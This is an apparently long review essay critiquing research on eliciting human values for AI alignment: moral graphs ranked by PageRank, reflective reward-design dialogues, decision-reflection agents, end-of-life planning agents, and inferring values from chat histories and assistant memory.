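Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages, to find the winning cards in each context. A web page scores highly if high-scoring pages link to it. In a moral graph, arrows point to the cards that people judged wiser, so a card scores highly if arrows lead to it from high-scoring cards.

In this example, one context has four cards, with the arrows A→B, C→B and B→D. B has two direct votes, D has one, and A and C have none. A card's score is the share of time that someone wandering through the graph would spend on it. At each step, she follows an arrow with probability 0.85, called the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to one of the four cards at random. No arrow leads out of D, so from there she always jumps at random.

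The random jumps give every card the same basic amount, x. If each letter stands for the card's score, then

x = 0.15/4 + 0.85 × D/4

A = C = x

B = x + 0.85 × (A + C) = 2.7x

D = x + 0.85 × B = 3.295x

The scores have to add up to 1, so 7.995x = 1 and x is about 0.125. That gives A and C 0.125 each, B about 0.34 and D about 0.41. D ranks first with a single vote because that vote comes from B, which passes on 85% of a score that already includes the votes from A and C.

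The paper compares this to filling an unusual job. One could ask everybody in the world to vote for a candidate, or ask everybody to name the best person they know for the job and then follow the referrals. The second method is more likely to find someone whom few people have heard of.

Following referrals assumes that judgements of wisdom are transitive, meaning that if B is wiser than A and D is wiser than B, then D is wiser than A. But the people who judged B wiser than A never had to compare A with D, and they might not have judged D wiser. For example, a mother may think igniting curiosity is wiser than instilling discipline, because a curious boy will eventually do his homework. Someone else may think letting the boy decide whether to do his homework is wiser than igniting curiosity. The mother may well think this is worse than discipline, but PageRank would count her vote towards it.

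Klingefjord and colleagues say that transitivity seems to hold for at least one step, and that more research is needed. Their evidence is a follow-up in which participants saw their own card beside two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. 89% agreed that their card was in a fair position. An appendix instead describes the 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" card who endorsed the winning card over their own. These are different questions, since a person can think a result is fair and still prefer their own card. Agreement about a neighbouring card also shows only that people accept a single arrow, while transitivity concerns cards two or more arrows apart.

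PageRank also divides a card's score among its outgoing arrows, so a card can outrank the cards that people judged wiser. If the example had a fifth card E and an arrow B→E, people would have judged both D and E wiser than B. The standard version of the algorithm would then give B 0.30 and D and E 0.24 each, so B would win the context.

### The trial and the six criteria

Klingefjord and colleagues set six criteria for a good alignment target, and treat each as a matter of degree.

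| Criterion | Meaning | Evidence from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | It gives clear guidance in particular situations | A sample dialogue |
| Generalizable | Its values carry over to new situations | Votes on cards from other scenarios |
| Scalable | It becomes wiser as more people take part | The rise of one card in the ranking |
| Robust | Outsiders with resources cannot easily sway it | Satisfaction of participants who began with ideological answers |
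| Legitimate | The people it affects recognize and endorse its values | A survey, with Pol.is for comparison |
| Auditable | People can read it and trace where it came from | Records linking cards to conversations |

The sample matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation, and the median participant finished in 15 minutes.

The graph is auditable mainly because anyone can read a winning card and trace it back to what individual participants said, which is impossible with a reward model. To show that the cards also give detailed guidance, one of the researchers played a parent whose son doesn't want to take his Ritalin, and GPT-4 chose suitable cards from the graph for each reply. The researchers contrast this with Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, which chose principles from its constitution for the same conversation. It kept saying that it could not give medical advice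 and recommending a talk with the doctor. The cards look like better instructions here, but this is a single conversation with two different models, and a designer of the method was asking the questions.

To test whether values generalize, participants were shown six cards, drawn from any of the three scenarios, and selected those they thought wise to apply in their own. They chose 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the other two, which fits the claim that values carry over. However, the software had picked the six cards for their similarity to the participant's own, which would shrink any difference. The result also casts some doubt on the claim that cards are fine-grained. If participants choose a card from an interview about abortion just as often for a question about rioters' weapons, the card may express something deep or may just be vague.

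The evidence on whether the method scales comes from how it ranked a value held by people with relevant experience. The researchers searched the chats about abortion for participants who said they had had one or considered it, and found 60 such conversations with 20 different values. The most common value, in 22% of them (about 13 people), was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' arrows, this card rose in the PageRank ordering, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. The algorithm had no information about who the experts were, and a process that could find them without it would be valuable. The researchers write in the abstract that this "often" happens, but they chart the rise of only this one card, and most of the people with relevant experience had expressed other values.

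To test robustness, the researchers had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was, then compared these ratings with answers to the question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" They found no correlation. People who opened with slogans were as satisfied as everyone else, which is evidence against the suspicion that they would feel the chatbot had tried to convert them. But the test did not involve an attempt to influence the graph, so we can learn little from it about whether a campaign could do so.

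Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that values cards are hard to fake, because only someone who lives by a value knows what it involves attending to. That would be a good safeguard if participants wrote the policies themselves, but in the published transcript the chatbot supplied some of them and the participant agreed. Someone who had only ever repeated a slogan could have agreed too. The claim covers only well-meaning people who defer to slogans on issues they haven't thought much about, and the paper leaves hackers and malicious participants for later work.

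A striking claim about the trial is that Republicans and Democrats agreed. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that disagreement over values is often an illusion, because people may be defending slogans rather than values or may have different contexts in mind. When a conflict is real, they say, there is often a third value that both sides consider wiser than their own. To support this, the Meaning Alignment Institute searched its data for cases where a Republican voted for one value, a Democrat voted for another, and both judged a third one wiser. It found some, but a single pair of voters is enough to make a case. The method also leaves out conflicts it cannot resolve, about 4% of the time by the paper's estimate, so the graph is bound to show more agreement than there is among the participants.

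In the survey on legitimacy, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented, and three quarters said they gained respect for the other participants. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's report, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking, and Republicans said so more often than Democrats. Edelman and Klingefjord cautioned that people were evaluating only the process. They expected satisfaction to fall once a graph had real consequences that some participants disliked.

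For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two exercises with 300 people each on Pol.is, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. One repeated the earlier public exercise that had produced principles such as "should be fun", starting from the same 25 statements. The other asked how ChatGPT should answer the girl considering an abortion, starting from 25 opening messages by MGE participants. MGE scored higher on every relevant survey question.

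It is hard to say why the MGE and Pol.is results differed. People in the MGE trial talked one-on-one with a chatbot for much of a quarter of an hour and saw their thoughts put into presentable form. On Pol.is, people discussing abortion started from the kind of raw opening messages that the MGE interview is designed to move beyond. A fairer test of values cards would give both groups the same chatbot and have it write a card for one group and an ordinary principle for the other.

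### Endorsement at the end of one sitting

Each participant had one interview, with one chatbot. Neither the paper nor its appendices report a retest, a second interviewer or a differently worded version of the same question. We therefore don't know whether people who felt represented at the end of the interview would hold the same value a month later. The woman in the transcript, for example, might not have reached "Religious Adherence" again, and she might have answered differently if the interviewer had asked more about her fear.

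The researchers did not measure people's values before the interviews, so the trial can't show that the interviews left those values unchanged. They also did not follow up, so it can't show that people still endorse their cards later and for their own reasons. The 71% who found the process clarifying may have found words for something they already cared about, or they may have accepted an attractive description that a chatbot offered them. Both would probably have felt much the same to them.

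Acceptance of a card is weak evidence on its own, because few people would object to most of what the cards contain. The researchers could have offered some participants a card from a stranger with different views and counted how many accepted it. If close to 90% had, the 89.1% figure would mean very little.

The scenarios also didn't involve participants' own passing wants, because participants were advising strangers and had nothing to gain from one answer over another. The father who wants to stay up playing his video game would have been a better test, because the interview would have to get past something he wants at that moment. The Meaning Alignment Institute claims in its 2025 announcement, *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, that software using structured models of value can tell lasting values such as honesty apart from passing wants, addictions and political slogans. The trial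 gives some support to this claim for slogans, but didn't test it for passing wants or addictions.

Klingefjord and colleagues do not claim to have measured stability. They expect values to change as people learn, so a person giving a different card after six months would not necessarily count against their theory. But the theory does predict that, if moral graphs record wisdom, people whose values change should move along the arrows more often than against them. A second round of interviews with the same 500 people could have tested this.

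The researchers list other limits themselves. All participants were American, so it is not yet known how the interview would work in countries such as Nigeria or China. Participants described how they themselves would respond, but the best values for a chatbot may differ from those for a person, for instance in therapy. When one side can win only if the other loses, there may be no wiser value to find. The researchers expect such cases to show up as loops in the graph, and suggest voting or separate models for them.

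### Larger graphs and trained models

In the 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later but outlined two ways to do it. Developers could identify the context at each point in a conversation, look up the winning card, and have people or a language model rate possible replies by how well each follows the card's policies. Or they could generate a reply for every card that applies and train the model to prefer replies based on higher-ranked cards. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were already training a model on a larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred that model.

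In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a graph with 100 scenarios and participants from around the world, and was looking for $50,000 to pay for it. In *Wise AI*, a funding page for the model, Klingefjord wrote that the most likely cause of failure was that a graph might have to be bigger than expected to improve much on existing methods. In his final report on that page, he wrote that the money had come from other sources, and he gave no results.

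Later work relied on synthetic data. The Meaning Alignment Institute lists among its projects a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for training an open model. It has since released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model. According to its model card, it was trained on synthetic conversations in which values play a large part. A model trained on such data cannot show whether values elicited from people make a good alignment target.

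No independent group appears to have published a replication of the trial, and nobody appears to have made a larger graph from new interviews. Edelman and colleagues repeat the 2024 results in their 2025 paper without adding to them. Their open research questions include whether MGE can work with larger and more diverse populations, and whether values elicited this way can reliably guide an AI agent to act as users would endorse.

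## User studies of reflective dialogue

Training a model from a moral graph takes several more steps after the interviews. Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA) takes fewer, because a language model uses the conversation directly to score an AI agent's behaviour. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, designed IRDA to learn one person's standards at a time, so it doesn't require merging cards or counting votes. They agree with Fischhoff that people construct their preferences in unfamiliar situations, and they want the system to help people do this.

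### From critiques to a reward

The running example is a simple computer game in which four agents share a grid of 36 squares, and each owns a quarter of it as an orchard. The blue agent gets points for picking apples and nothing for picking up garbage. A user tells the system that the blue agent should act respectfully, and then has to work out what respectful behavior means in this game.

The system groups more than a thousand recorded runs of the game by similarity and shows the user the most typical run from each group, so that the examples are varied. The user writes one to three sentences about each run, saying whether the agent was respectful and why. The system then uses a language model to generate a hypothesis from these critiques about which features the user is going by, and to list others they may have ignored. For instance, the hypothesis might be that the user cares whether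 the agent stays in its own orchard, and the list might include whether it picks up garbage or steals apples. The user replies to both, and can judge the same runs again if their view has changed.

The system then asks about the cases it is least sure of. For each run in a separate pool, the language model assigns one probability to the label "respectful" and another to "disrespectful". Its uncertainty is

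U = 1 − |p(aligned) − p(misaligned)|

Suppose the blue agent enters a neighbour's orchard in one run and clears away garbage, and the model gives "respectful" a probability of 0.55 and "disrespectful" 0.45. U is one minus the gap between them, or 0.90. In another run the agent strips the neighbour's trees, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.98, and U is 0.04. The system asks the user about the garbage run, which has the higher U, then adds the answer to the transcript and recalculates. It repeats this process until no run has a U above a set threshold. The model can then score any new run, giving a reward of 1 if "respectful" is the more likely label and 0 if not.

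U measures the language model's uncertainty, which may not match the user's. Someone could be torn about a run that the model is highly certain about, and the system would never bring it up. The system also treats a user's definition as stable once they confirm that it is, but their confirmation means only that they have no more changes to make after a few minutes.

### Two small studies

In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo, with an average age of 24, spent about 16 minutes in the dialogue and then labelled 50 more runs as respectful or not. Blair and colleagues used 20 of these labels to test the system and the other 30 to train neural networks for comparison. One label was much more common than the other, so they measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on respectful and disrespectful runs and is 50% for guessing.

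Models that used the whole dialogue scored 68%, compared with 59% for a baseline without the reflective part. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 5 to 13 points (p = .002). Neural networks trained on each person's own 30 labels also scored 59%, so a few explained examples were more useful than 30 labels without explanations. A single network trained on all participants' labels scored 48%, no better than guessing, because people meant such different things by "respect". One participant cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others considered seven features each.

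The second study had nine participants and used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. In each dilemma, a car's brakes have failed and it must either stay on course or swerve, with different victims in each case. Predictions were 65% accurate with the reflective dialogue and 53% accurate without it. The interval for the difference ran from 4 to 27 points, and p was .05, the conventional threshold for significance.

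Neural networks trained on 30 of each person's choices did much better here, at 79%. They had the advantages of a ready-made numerical description of each dilemma and training labels from the same sitting as the test labels. Still, the result suggests that a conversation about six examples is a poor substitute for 30 quick choices when the relevant features are already known. Blair and colleagues conclude that the dialogue is most useful when people disagree and there is little data on each of them. They built the 2025 system on GPT-3.5, so current models would probably score higher with or without the dialogue.

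Both studies measured something narrower than a stable value. Participants said what they considered respectful in a game about apples, and the task didn't require the system to learn whether they cared about respect. The system could learn which replies the father with the video game considers respectful, but not whether being respectful matters more to him than finishing his level.

### Labels collected after the dialogue

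All the test labels came after the dialogue, and no separate group labelled the runs without dialogue. In a longer account of the same studies, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), Blair and colleagues explain that they built the baseline from what the same participants had said before the system made its suggestions. The baseline therefore had to predict people's later judgements from their earlier statements.

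Suppose a participant first says that a respectful agent stays in its own orchard. The system suggests that she also consider garbage, and she decides that cleaning up for a neighbour is respectful. She later labels a run in which the agent does this as respectful. The baseline correctly applies her original definition and classifies the run as disrespectful, which counts as an error. If she had labelled the run before the dialogue, the same classification would have counted as correct.

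Participants described changes like this in interviews. Many had started with simple ideas about boundaries, and at least five reconsidered or revised them because of the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues write that these suggestions "actively shaped" people's definitions, and count this in favour of reflective dialogue. But accuracy could be higher either because the dialogue revealed values people already held or because it gave them new ones. The woman may have cared about tidiness all along without thinking to mention it, or she may have started caring about it because the system suggested it. The researchers found 12 features in the conversations about respect, but do not report which ones participants had raised themselves.

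Some evidence suggests that the dialogue did more than change people's minds. Only 7 of the 21 participants in the first study used the revision loop, and only 1 of the 9 in the second, where one participant said their "rules remained consistent throughout". Blair and colleagues argue that accuracy improved in the second study because reflection helps people communicate views they already hold. That is plausible, but the study was very small, and people can change a definition without judging the old examples again. It would help to know whether accuracy in the first study improved as much for the 14 people who didn't revise as for the 7 who did.

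The two accounts also describe the baseline differently. In the 2024 version, it lacked both the suggestions and the user's explanations of the uncertain cases. In the 2025 version, it included such cases and lacked only the reflective dialogue. The scores are identical in both. If the earlier description is right, part of the gain may come simply from having another explained example.

The result would be much easier to interpret if the researchers also collected labels before the dialogue and again some weeks later. They could then test both models on all three sets.

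| Where the dialogue model beats the baseline | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Before, just after and weeks later | The dialogue brought out a standard the person already used |
| Just after and weeks later, but not before | The dialogue changed the standard, and the change lasted |
| Just after only | The dialogue had a passing effect |

Asking for labels early could itself change participants' definitions, since they said that judging examples also made them refine those definitions. A comparison group that labels the runs each time without the dialogue would show how much of the change comes from practice. A lasting change could still be due to either learning or steering. To test which, the system could give half the participants suggestions about garbage and the other half suggestions about stolen apples. If the two groups ended up with different ideas of respect, the choice of suggestions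 would have influenced the result.

Some researchers doubt that the earlier label should count for more than a later one. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, argue that values take shape in particular situations, so users should keep shaping an AI system's behaviour as they use it. On this view, changing a definition is not a failure. The team asked 12 researchers to keep a diary for the two weeks before a workshop, recording moments when a language model's response did not fit.

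### Asking about what is missing

A group at Delft University of Technology has tried to broaden people's thinking without telling them what to consider. In an earlier study, *Reflection Before Action* (2025), Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues had 40 people write about a decision such as whether to have children. Most thought they had covered more angles, and in more depth, than the researchers' coding showed.

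The group's next system, Reflecti-Mate, looks for these gaps. People first write their thoughts about a big decision without help, until they have nothing to add. A language model then sorts the thoughts into three main kinds: internal ones about feelings and personal values, external ones about facts, constraints and other people, and experiential ones about the past. Each kind gets a score equal to the number of thoughts plus the number of elaborations on them. For example, someone considering a job abroad might write three thoughts about her feelings and elaborate on two of them, mention the salary once, and say nothing about past experience. She would score 5 for internal thoughts, 1 for external and 0 for experiential.

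The agent either explores the least developed kind of thought or asks a follow-up about something the person has mentioned only briefly. For this woman, exploring would mean asking about her past, for example what lessons from earlier experiences might help her. The exploratory questions come from a fixed list, and the prompt for follow-ups forbids the model to introduce opinions or new perspectives. An IRDA user may learn from the system that garbage could matter, whereas this agent would only ask the woman about her past. It therefore has less room to steer people, although a question like "what does your heart want?" presumes that feelings should count.

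In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) tested the system of that name with 128 people facing a major decision, such as whether to buy a home or end a relationship. Half used Reflecti-Mate. The other half used a plain agent that ran on the same language model and was instructed to broaden and deepen their reflection, but kept no scores. Of those who used Reflecti-Mate, 72% agreed that its questions had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% for the plain agent. The share who said the questions had helped them elaborate did not differ significantly (72% for Reflecti-Mate and 79% for the plain agent).

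The researchers also counted words that psychologists associate with different kinds of thinking. People who talked with the plain agent used mostly analytical language, even if they had begun by writing about their emotions. People who talked with Reflecti-Mate used a more even mix. The plain agent had neutral instructions but still affected which kinds of reasons people gave, which matters for anyone eliciting values.

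However, the word counts depend partly on the questions, because the researchers counted past-tense verbs as a sign of intuition, and people asked about their past will use the past tense. Their claim that Reflecti-Mate preserved each person's dominant style is harder to accept. Among people who started with the most intuitive language, such language dropped at least as much with Reflecti-Mate (effect size −1.86) as with the plain agent (−1.60). Some drop was likely anyway, because people selected for an extreme first score usually score closer to average the second time.

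Reflecti-Mate's unaided writing phase provides a baseline from before the conversation, which IRDA lacks. But this baseline measures people's language, and Tarvirdians and colleagues did not contact participants again to see what they decided or whether the same things still mattered to them.

### Showing people their own pattern

Reflecti-Mate is built on the assumption that someone who writes a lot about one kind of consideration is neglecting the others. *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, August 2026) checked this assumption by asking participants. Whenever the agent would have changed direction, it paused and described the pattern it had found, such as a strong focus on feelings. It then asked whether the person recognized the pattern, why it might be there, and what they would like to explore next, without revealing which direction it would have chosen.

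The study collected 232 such moments from 62 people facing big decisions. In 27.6% of them, people said they had deliberately concentrated on what mattered most. In others, they named an emotion such as guilt, described a habit of mind, or had no idea why. People gave eight different kinds of reason for one set of 19 moments that looked nearly the same to the agent. How much someone talks about a subject is therefore weak evidence of how much they value it. The exact percentages are less certain, since one researcher coded the answers and the codes from four language models matched hers only moderately.

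In 45.3% of moments, people chose the direction the agent would have taken. When they continued the conversation, 74.4% of their choices led away from the kind of thought that had dominated so far. Tarvirdians and colleagues think this suggests that seeing the pattern encourages people to broaden their thinking. But with three kinds of thought to choose from, someone picking at random would move away from the dominant one about 67% of the time, and the study had no group that chose without seeing the pattern.

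People recognized the agent's description in 89.2% of moments. As in the moral graph trial, nobody checked whether people would also have accepted a false description. The researchers acknowledge that people may have made up their reasons afterwards, and that the questions may have led them to see patterns they would not otherwise have noticed. The researchers did not test whether people would give the same reasons on another day.

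### Rehearsing end-of-life decisions

In advance care planning, people say which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people in Singapore aged 40 or over trained an AI agent to make such decisions for them. Participants selected the daily activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. For each, they first said whether they would want CPR, then saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons. The system included their answers in the agent's instructions for the next scenario.

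Participants agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations (86.7%). The agent's recommendation matched the person's original choice in 56 cases (75%) and contradicted it in 19. In nine of those 19 cases, the person then said that the agent's decision matched what they would want. Sim and colleagues recognize this as the agent influencing the person, but they still count these cases towards the agreement rate.

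The round-by-round results suggest that the agent had learned little about people's values. After the first scenario, 57 of its 60 recommendations repeated the person's choice from the previous scenario, even though the medical situation had changed. The agent matched 44 of people's 60 choices in these later scenarios, and a program that always repeated the previous answer would have matched 43. In at least five of the nine cases where people changed their minds, they switched to their own answer from the previous scenario, which the agent had recommended with reasons.

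Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one of their stated preferences between scenarios. The activities they valued hardly changed, while their goals of care and their tolerance for pain and cost varied more. One participant lowered both tolerance ratings from 5 to 1 after reading about long-term dependency and a nursing home. This is only weak evidence that the activities were stable values and the ratings were not. People could select as many activities as they liked, so they had little reason to drop any, and some changed their settings to instruct the agent. Everything also happened in one session, and nobody answered the same scenario twice.

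One participant said she didn't know how to speak for herself, but the bot gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". Another felt "the bot was training me" to plan properly. A third found it too agreeable and wanted it to challenge him. These comments suggest people found the exercise useful, but they are no better evidence of accuracy than the praise for the moral graph interview.

In the group discussion, a woman whose husband had died explained that she had chosen CPR in most scenarios although she knew it often fails. She wanted her children to know that somebody had tried, so they would not feel guilty. An agent could predict her answers perfectly by assuming that she wanted to live as long as possible, but it would make the wrong decision once prolonging her life became a burden to her children.

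## Reading values from long chat histories and user memory

The methods covered so far need people to set aside time to talk about what matters to them. An assistant that keeps user memory may already have a year's record of what someone has asked for, complained about and put off, and software can look for values in that record without asking the person anything. The requests come from many days, and people usually make them to get something done, not to impress an interviewer. But most of them express momentary preferences, so the software has to work out which ones reflect stable values.

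### From messages to a claim about a person

Suppose the father with the video game has used the same assistant since September. Until January he mostly asks about recipes, school letters and getting small children to sleep. In February he sends nineteen requests between midnight and two in the morning, nearly all about the game or staying awake. That month he also asks once for a hospital's visiting hours and once for help with a message to his brother about their mother. The late-night requests stop in March.

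Suppose a father whose mother is in hospital can't sleep for a month and plays a game to pass the time. He repeatedly asks a chatbot about the game, and he also asks about hospital visiting hours. The memory software stores details that seem likely to be useful again, so it may keep the requests about the game and drop the visiting hours. It then summarises the selected messages in a short note, such as "User enjoys gaming late at night", which leaves out the dates. A model that later infers his values from these notes could reasonably conclude that he cares more about fun and independence than about rest. If the notes had included the dates and the hospital, the same model would more likely conclude that he was gaming because he couldn't sleep during a bad month when his mother was ill.

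The software should also update its notes as circumstances change, but nothing he writes in March contradicts the note about gaming. He has only stopped asking, perhaps because he is sleeping again or has switched to another assistant. In June he asks for ideas for a free weekend, and the software has to retrieve relevant notes. Standard systems look for notes that are close in meaning to the request, so they may bring up an old note that later events have made obsolete, as *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out. The gaming note is about leisure, so it matches. The assistant suggests a late night with the game, and he accepts because it sounds pleasant, which gives the software more evidence for the note.

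The number of requests also makes the wrong reading look better supported than it is. Suppose the odds are even that he loves gaming at night, and each late request is twice as likely if he does. Nineteen independent requests would raise the odds to more than 500,000 to 1 (2¹⁹). But one bad month could produce all nineteen, so they count for little more than a single observation, and the odds stay near 2 to 1. The same nineteen requests spread over ten months would be much better evidence of a value.

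### A month of chat and a two-hour interview

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether a model could infer values from chat histories, using 20 participants aged 20 to 29. Each chatted for about a month with a chatbot called Day, sending 159 messages on average, and filled in the PVQ-RR, Schwartz's values questionnaire. Day ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and was instructed to behave like a good friend and never admit to being an AI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then inferred each person's values from the chats, and participants judged the results in a two-hour interview.

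Yun and colleagues wanted values to come up naturally, so Day's basic instructions didn't mention them. The conversations were still partly guided, because before each session Gemini read the person's earlier messages and wrote a strategy for Day. In one version of the prompt for this strategy, the researchers asked Gemini about the person's "core motivations, fears, values".

One part of the three-part interview tested how well AI extracts values. The researchers showed participants a graph of the topics in their chats, about 110 per person, arranged around six areas of life such as work and leisure. Participants gave the graph 3.95 out of 5 for representing their values accurately.

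To test how well AI embodies a person's values, the researchers had four versions of a model answer five questions as if they were the participant. Two questions were about wealth and community, and the other three were ones that participants had said they would ask a possible new friend. The first version received the participant's chats, the second only the questionnaire scores, the third random values, and the fourth instructions to be the participant's opposite. Participants rated the answers without knowing which version had produced each one. On a scale from 0 ("not like me at all") to 100 ("very much like me"), the chat version scored 77, the questionnaire version 73, the random version 51 and the opposite version 35.

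A month of conversation did only slightly better than a short questionnaire. Even that small lead may reflect style, because participants rated both the content of the answers and their wording, and the version with access to the chats could copy someone's filler words or mention her fear of heights.

In the last part, which tested how well AI explains values, participants saw how Gemini had filled in the PVQ-RR on their behalf, with reasons and evidence from their chats. Gemini's ratings matched the participants' own 30.1% of the time and were within one point 63.6% of the time. For whole values, its scores correlated with theirs at about 0.58, which the researchers call moderate.

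These figures are less impressive than they look. On a six-point scale, a random guess lands within one point of the right answer between a third and half of the time, depending on the answer. A guess based only on how people usually respond would do better still. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Gemini came within one point on 74.6% of the items about forming one's own opinions, but its kappa there was 0.01. Its kappa averages about 0.25 across the nineteen values and is highest for humility, at 0.48.

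The 0.58 correlation has a similar problem. If most people put loyalty to friends above wealth, a profile that does the same will correlate with almost anyone's answers. Comparing each AI profile with other participants' questionnaires would show how much of the correlation is specific to the person profiled.

Gemini also consistently overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that this tendency came from the model's training data. The topics people discussed may also have contributed, since only 6% of them concerned culture. Someone who keeps a religious fast every year could chat for a month about exams and holidays without mentioning it. Either way, collecting data from more users would not average out the error, and an assistant that relied on such profiles would treat religious or traditional people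 as more individualistic than they are.

### Whether being convinced is evidence

After the interview, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, but they could believe this about AI in general and still think Gemini had got their own values wrong. When participants compared two charts of their values without knowing the source, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own questionnaire.

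One participant's experience shows why a person's being convinced by a model's explanation is poor evidence that the model is right. He had rated the importance of his country being secure and stable as a 5. Gemini gave it a 2, explaining on his behalf that he didn't really think about it. The subject had never come up in the chats, so the model had treated his silence as indifference. When he read the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

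He may have learned something about himself, or he may have disowned a value he holds because the explanation was fluent. One could test whether he endorses the lower rating by seeing if he still gives it a month later, without the explanation in front of him. Yun and colleagues recognise this danger and say they measured how people perceive an AI's understanding, not how accurate it is.

Some participants had better grounds for deferring to the model. One realised that she had misread questions about leadership. Another had rated caring for nature 5 and thought Gemini's rating of 2 was fair, because she did little to protect it. But a person can care about nature and fail to act on it, so her inaction doesn't by itself justify the lower rating. Participants also caught poor reasoning by the model. It had cited one man's cheap kebab lunch as a sign that he didn't care about wealth, although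 he had rated being wealthy 5.

As with the cards in the moral graph trial, a stronger test would include explanations written for other people. Participants did see a chart that reversed Gemini's estimate of their values, but they could reject that chart without recognising themselves in the details of the original.

### What ChatGPT stored

Unlike Day, which was designed for a study, ChatGPT is a commercial product that people use for their own purposes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined what it had stored about 80 regular users, recruited through Prolific. The users requested their chat histories under the GDPR, the EU law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and donated the histories to the researchers. ChatGPT saves memories with an internal tool that leaves traces in the history. The researchers searched for these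 traces and found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the 80 users, along with the message that had led to each one.

Only 4% of the memories followed a message with words such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT created the other 96% without any request the researchers could detect. They may have missed some requests, because the search terms the paper lists are in English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages. OpenAI's policy allows ChatGPT to save details without being asked if they might be useful later.

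A language model sorted the memories by content. It found personal data, such as names, in 28% of them and specially protected data, most often about health, in 7%. It also found that 52% described something psychological. Of these, 73% recorded desires, 16% intentions, 14% emotions and 11% beliefs, with some memories in more than one category.

Dash and colleagues regard desires and intentions as longer-lasting than emotions, so they conclude that ChatGPT favours durable information. But their category of desires covers preferences, wishes, aspirations and goals, which mixes momentary preferences with stable values. Wanting a new phone and wanting to be a patient father would both belong in it. The researchers did not later ask people whether they still wanted the same things. Their definition of beliefs includes values, and beliefs appear in only about 6% of the memories.

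The paper's main accuracy figure is that 84% of the memories come directly from what users said. This figure measures shared wording, and the comparison text included memories ChatGPT had saved earlier, so the model's own phrases could count as support. The figure falls to 63% when the comparison covers only the user's messages in the same conversation. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the person's history, which is more informative. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. GPT-4o could not see files users had uploaded, so some of the low ratings are probably unfair.

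When one person asked for bands like Nirvana, the system saved the memory "User likes Nirvana". That is a reasonable guess, though the person might have been making a playlist for a friend. Another memory recorded the new occupation of what appears to be a fictional character.

Even a memory fully supported by a person's messages can mislead about their values. The father repeatedly asked about his game late at night in February, so a note that he often plays late would match his messages. The audit can show whether ChatGPT recorded a request accurately, but not whether it recorded something the person cares about in the long term.

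### Old notes, surface cues and thin evidence

Benchmarks from 2026 test several of these steps separately. Chao and colleagues examined updating. In one of their examples, a user says he enjoys cycling to work every day, and months later mentions that he has broken his leg playing basketball, but he never says he has stopped cycling. The researchers used language models to generate 400 such scenarios, had experts check and edit them, and buried the relevant messages in long chat histories.

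They then asked about each scenario in three ways. A direct question might be whether the user still cycles to work. A misleading one might request a bicycle maintenance plan on the grounds that he rides every day. The third would request a commuting plan for the week, which tests whether the system applies what it knows without a hint.

The best existing model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave acceptable answers 55% of the time. When the old and new messages concerned the same fact, such as where someone lives, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of the misleading ones. When it had to infer the change from something else, as with the broken leg, the figures were 69% and 14%. It often identified a memory as out of date when asked directly, but accepted the memory as current when the user's question assumed it was.

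Separate memory software mostly did no better. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems, retrieved the new information for about three quarters of the direct and misleading questions. But when new information arrived and LightMem recalled the corresponding old entry, it marked that entry for updating only 3.3% of the time. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that reviews old notes whenever new information arrives, and it scored 68% overall, but it still did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests such as the commuting plan. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

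Updating a value is harder than updating a fact. A user who breaks a leg has to stop cycling but may still care about fresh air or driving less. Every scenario in STALE contains a change, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a system would discard information that still holds. In the father's case, good software would have to keep the note about his children through February, when he hardly mentioned them, and treat the note about gaming as doubtful after March.

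In *Connecting the Dots*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) study pattern inference using their RefMem-Bench, a set of 26,449 questions about long dialogues. Of these, 4,394 require inferring someone's values, preferences or way of making decisions from repeated behaviour. In one example, a memory system took the word "apologized" at face value and missed the speaker's habit of shifting blame.

Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 45% on questions with four options and one right answer, where guessing would give 25%. The paper's own method, trained on part of the benchmark, raised this to 66%. When the models had to write a short answer instead, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 21% and the paper's method scored 33%. These results combine eight kinds of question, and most of the models tested are small or old, so they are little evidence of how well a leading model now infers values. The right answers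 also came from annotators who read the dialogues, so a high score means that a model agrees with careful outsiders, though the speakers themselves might not.

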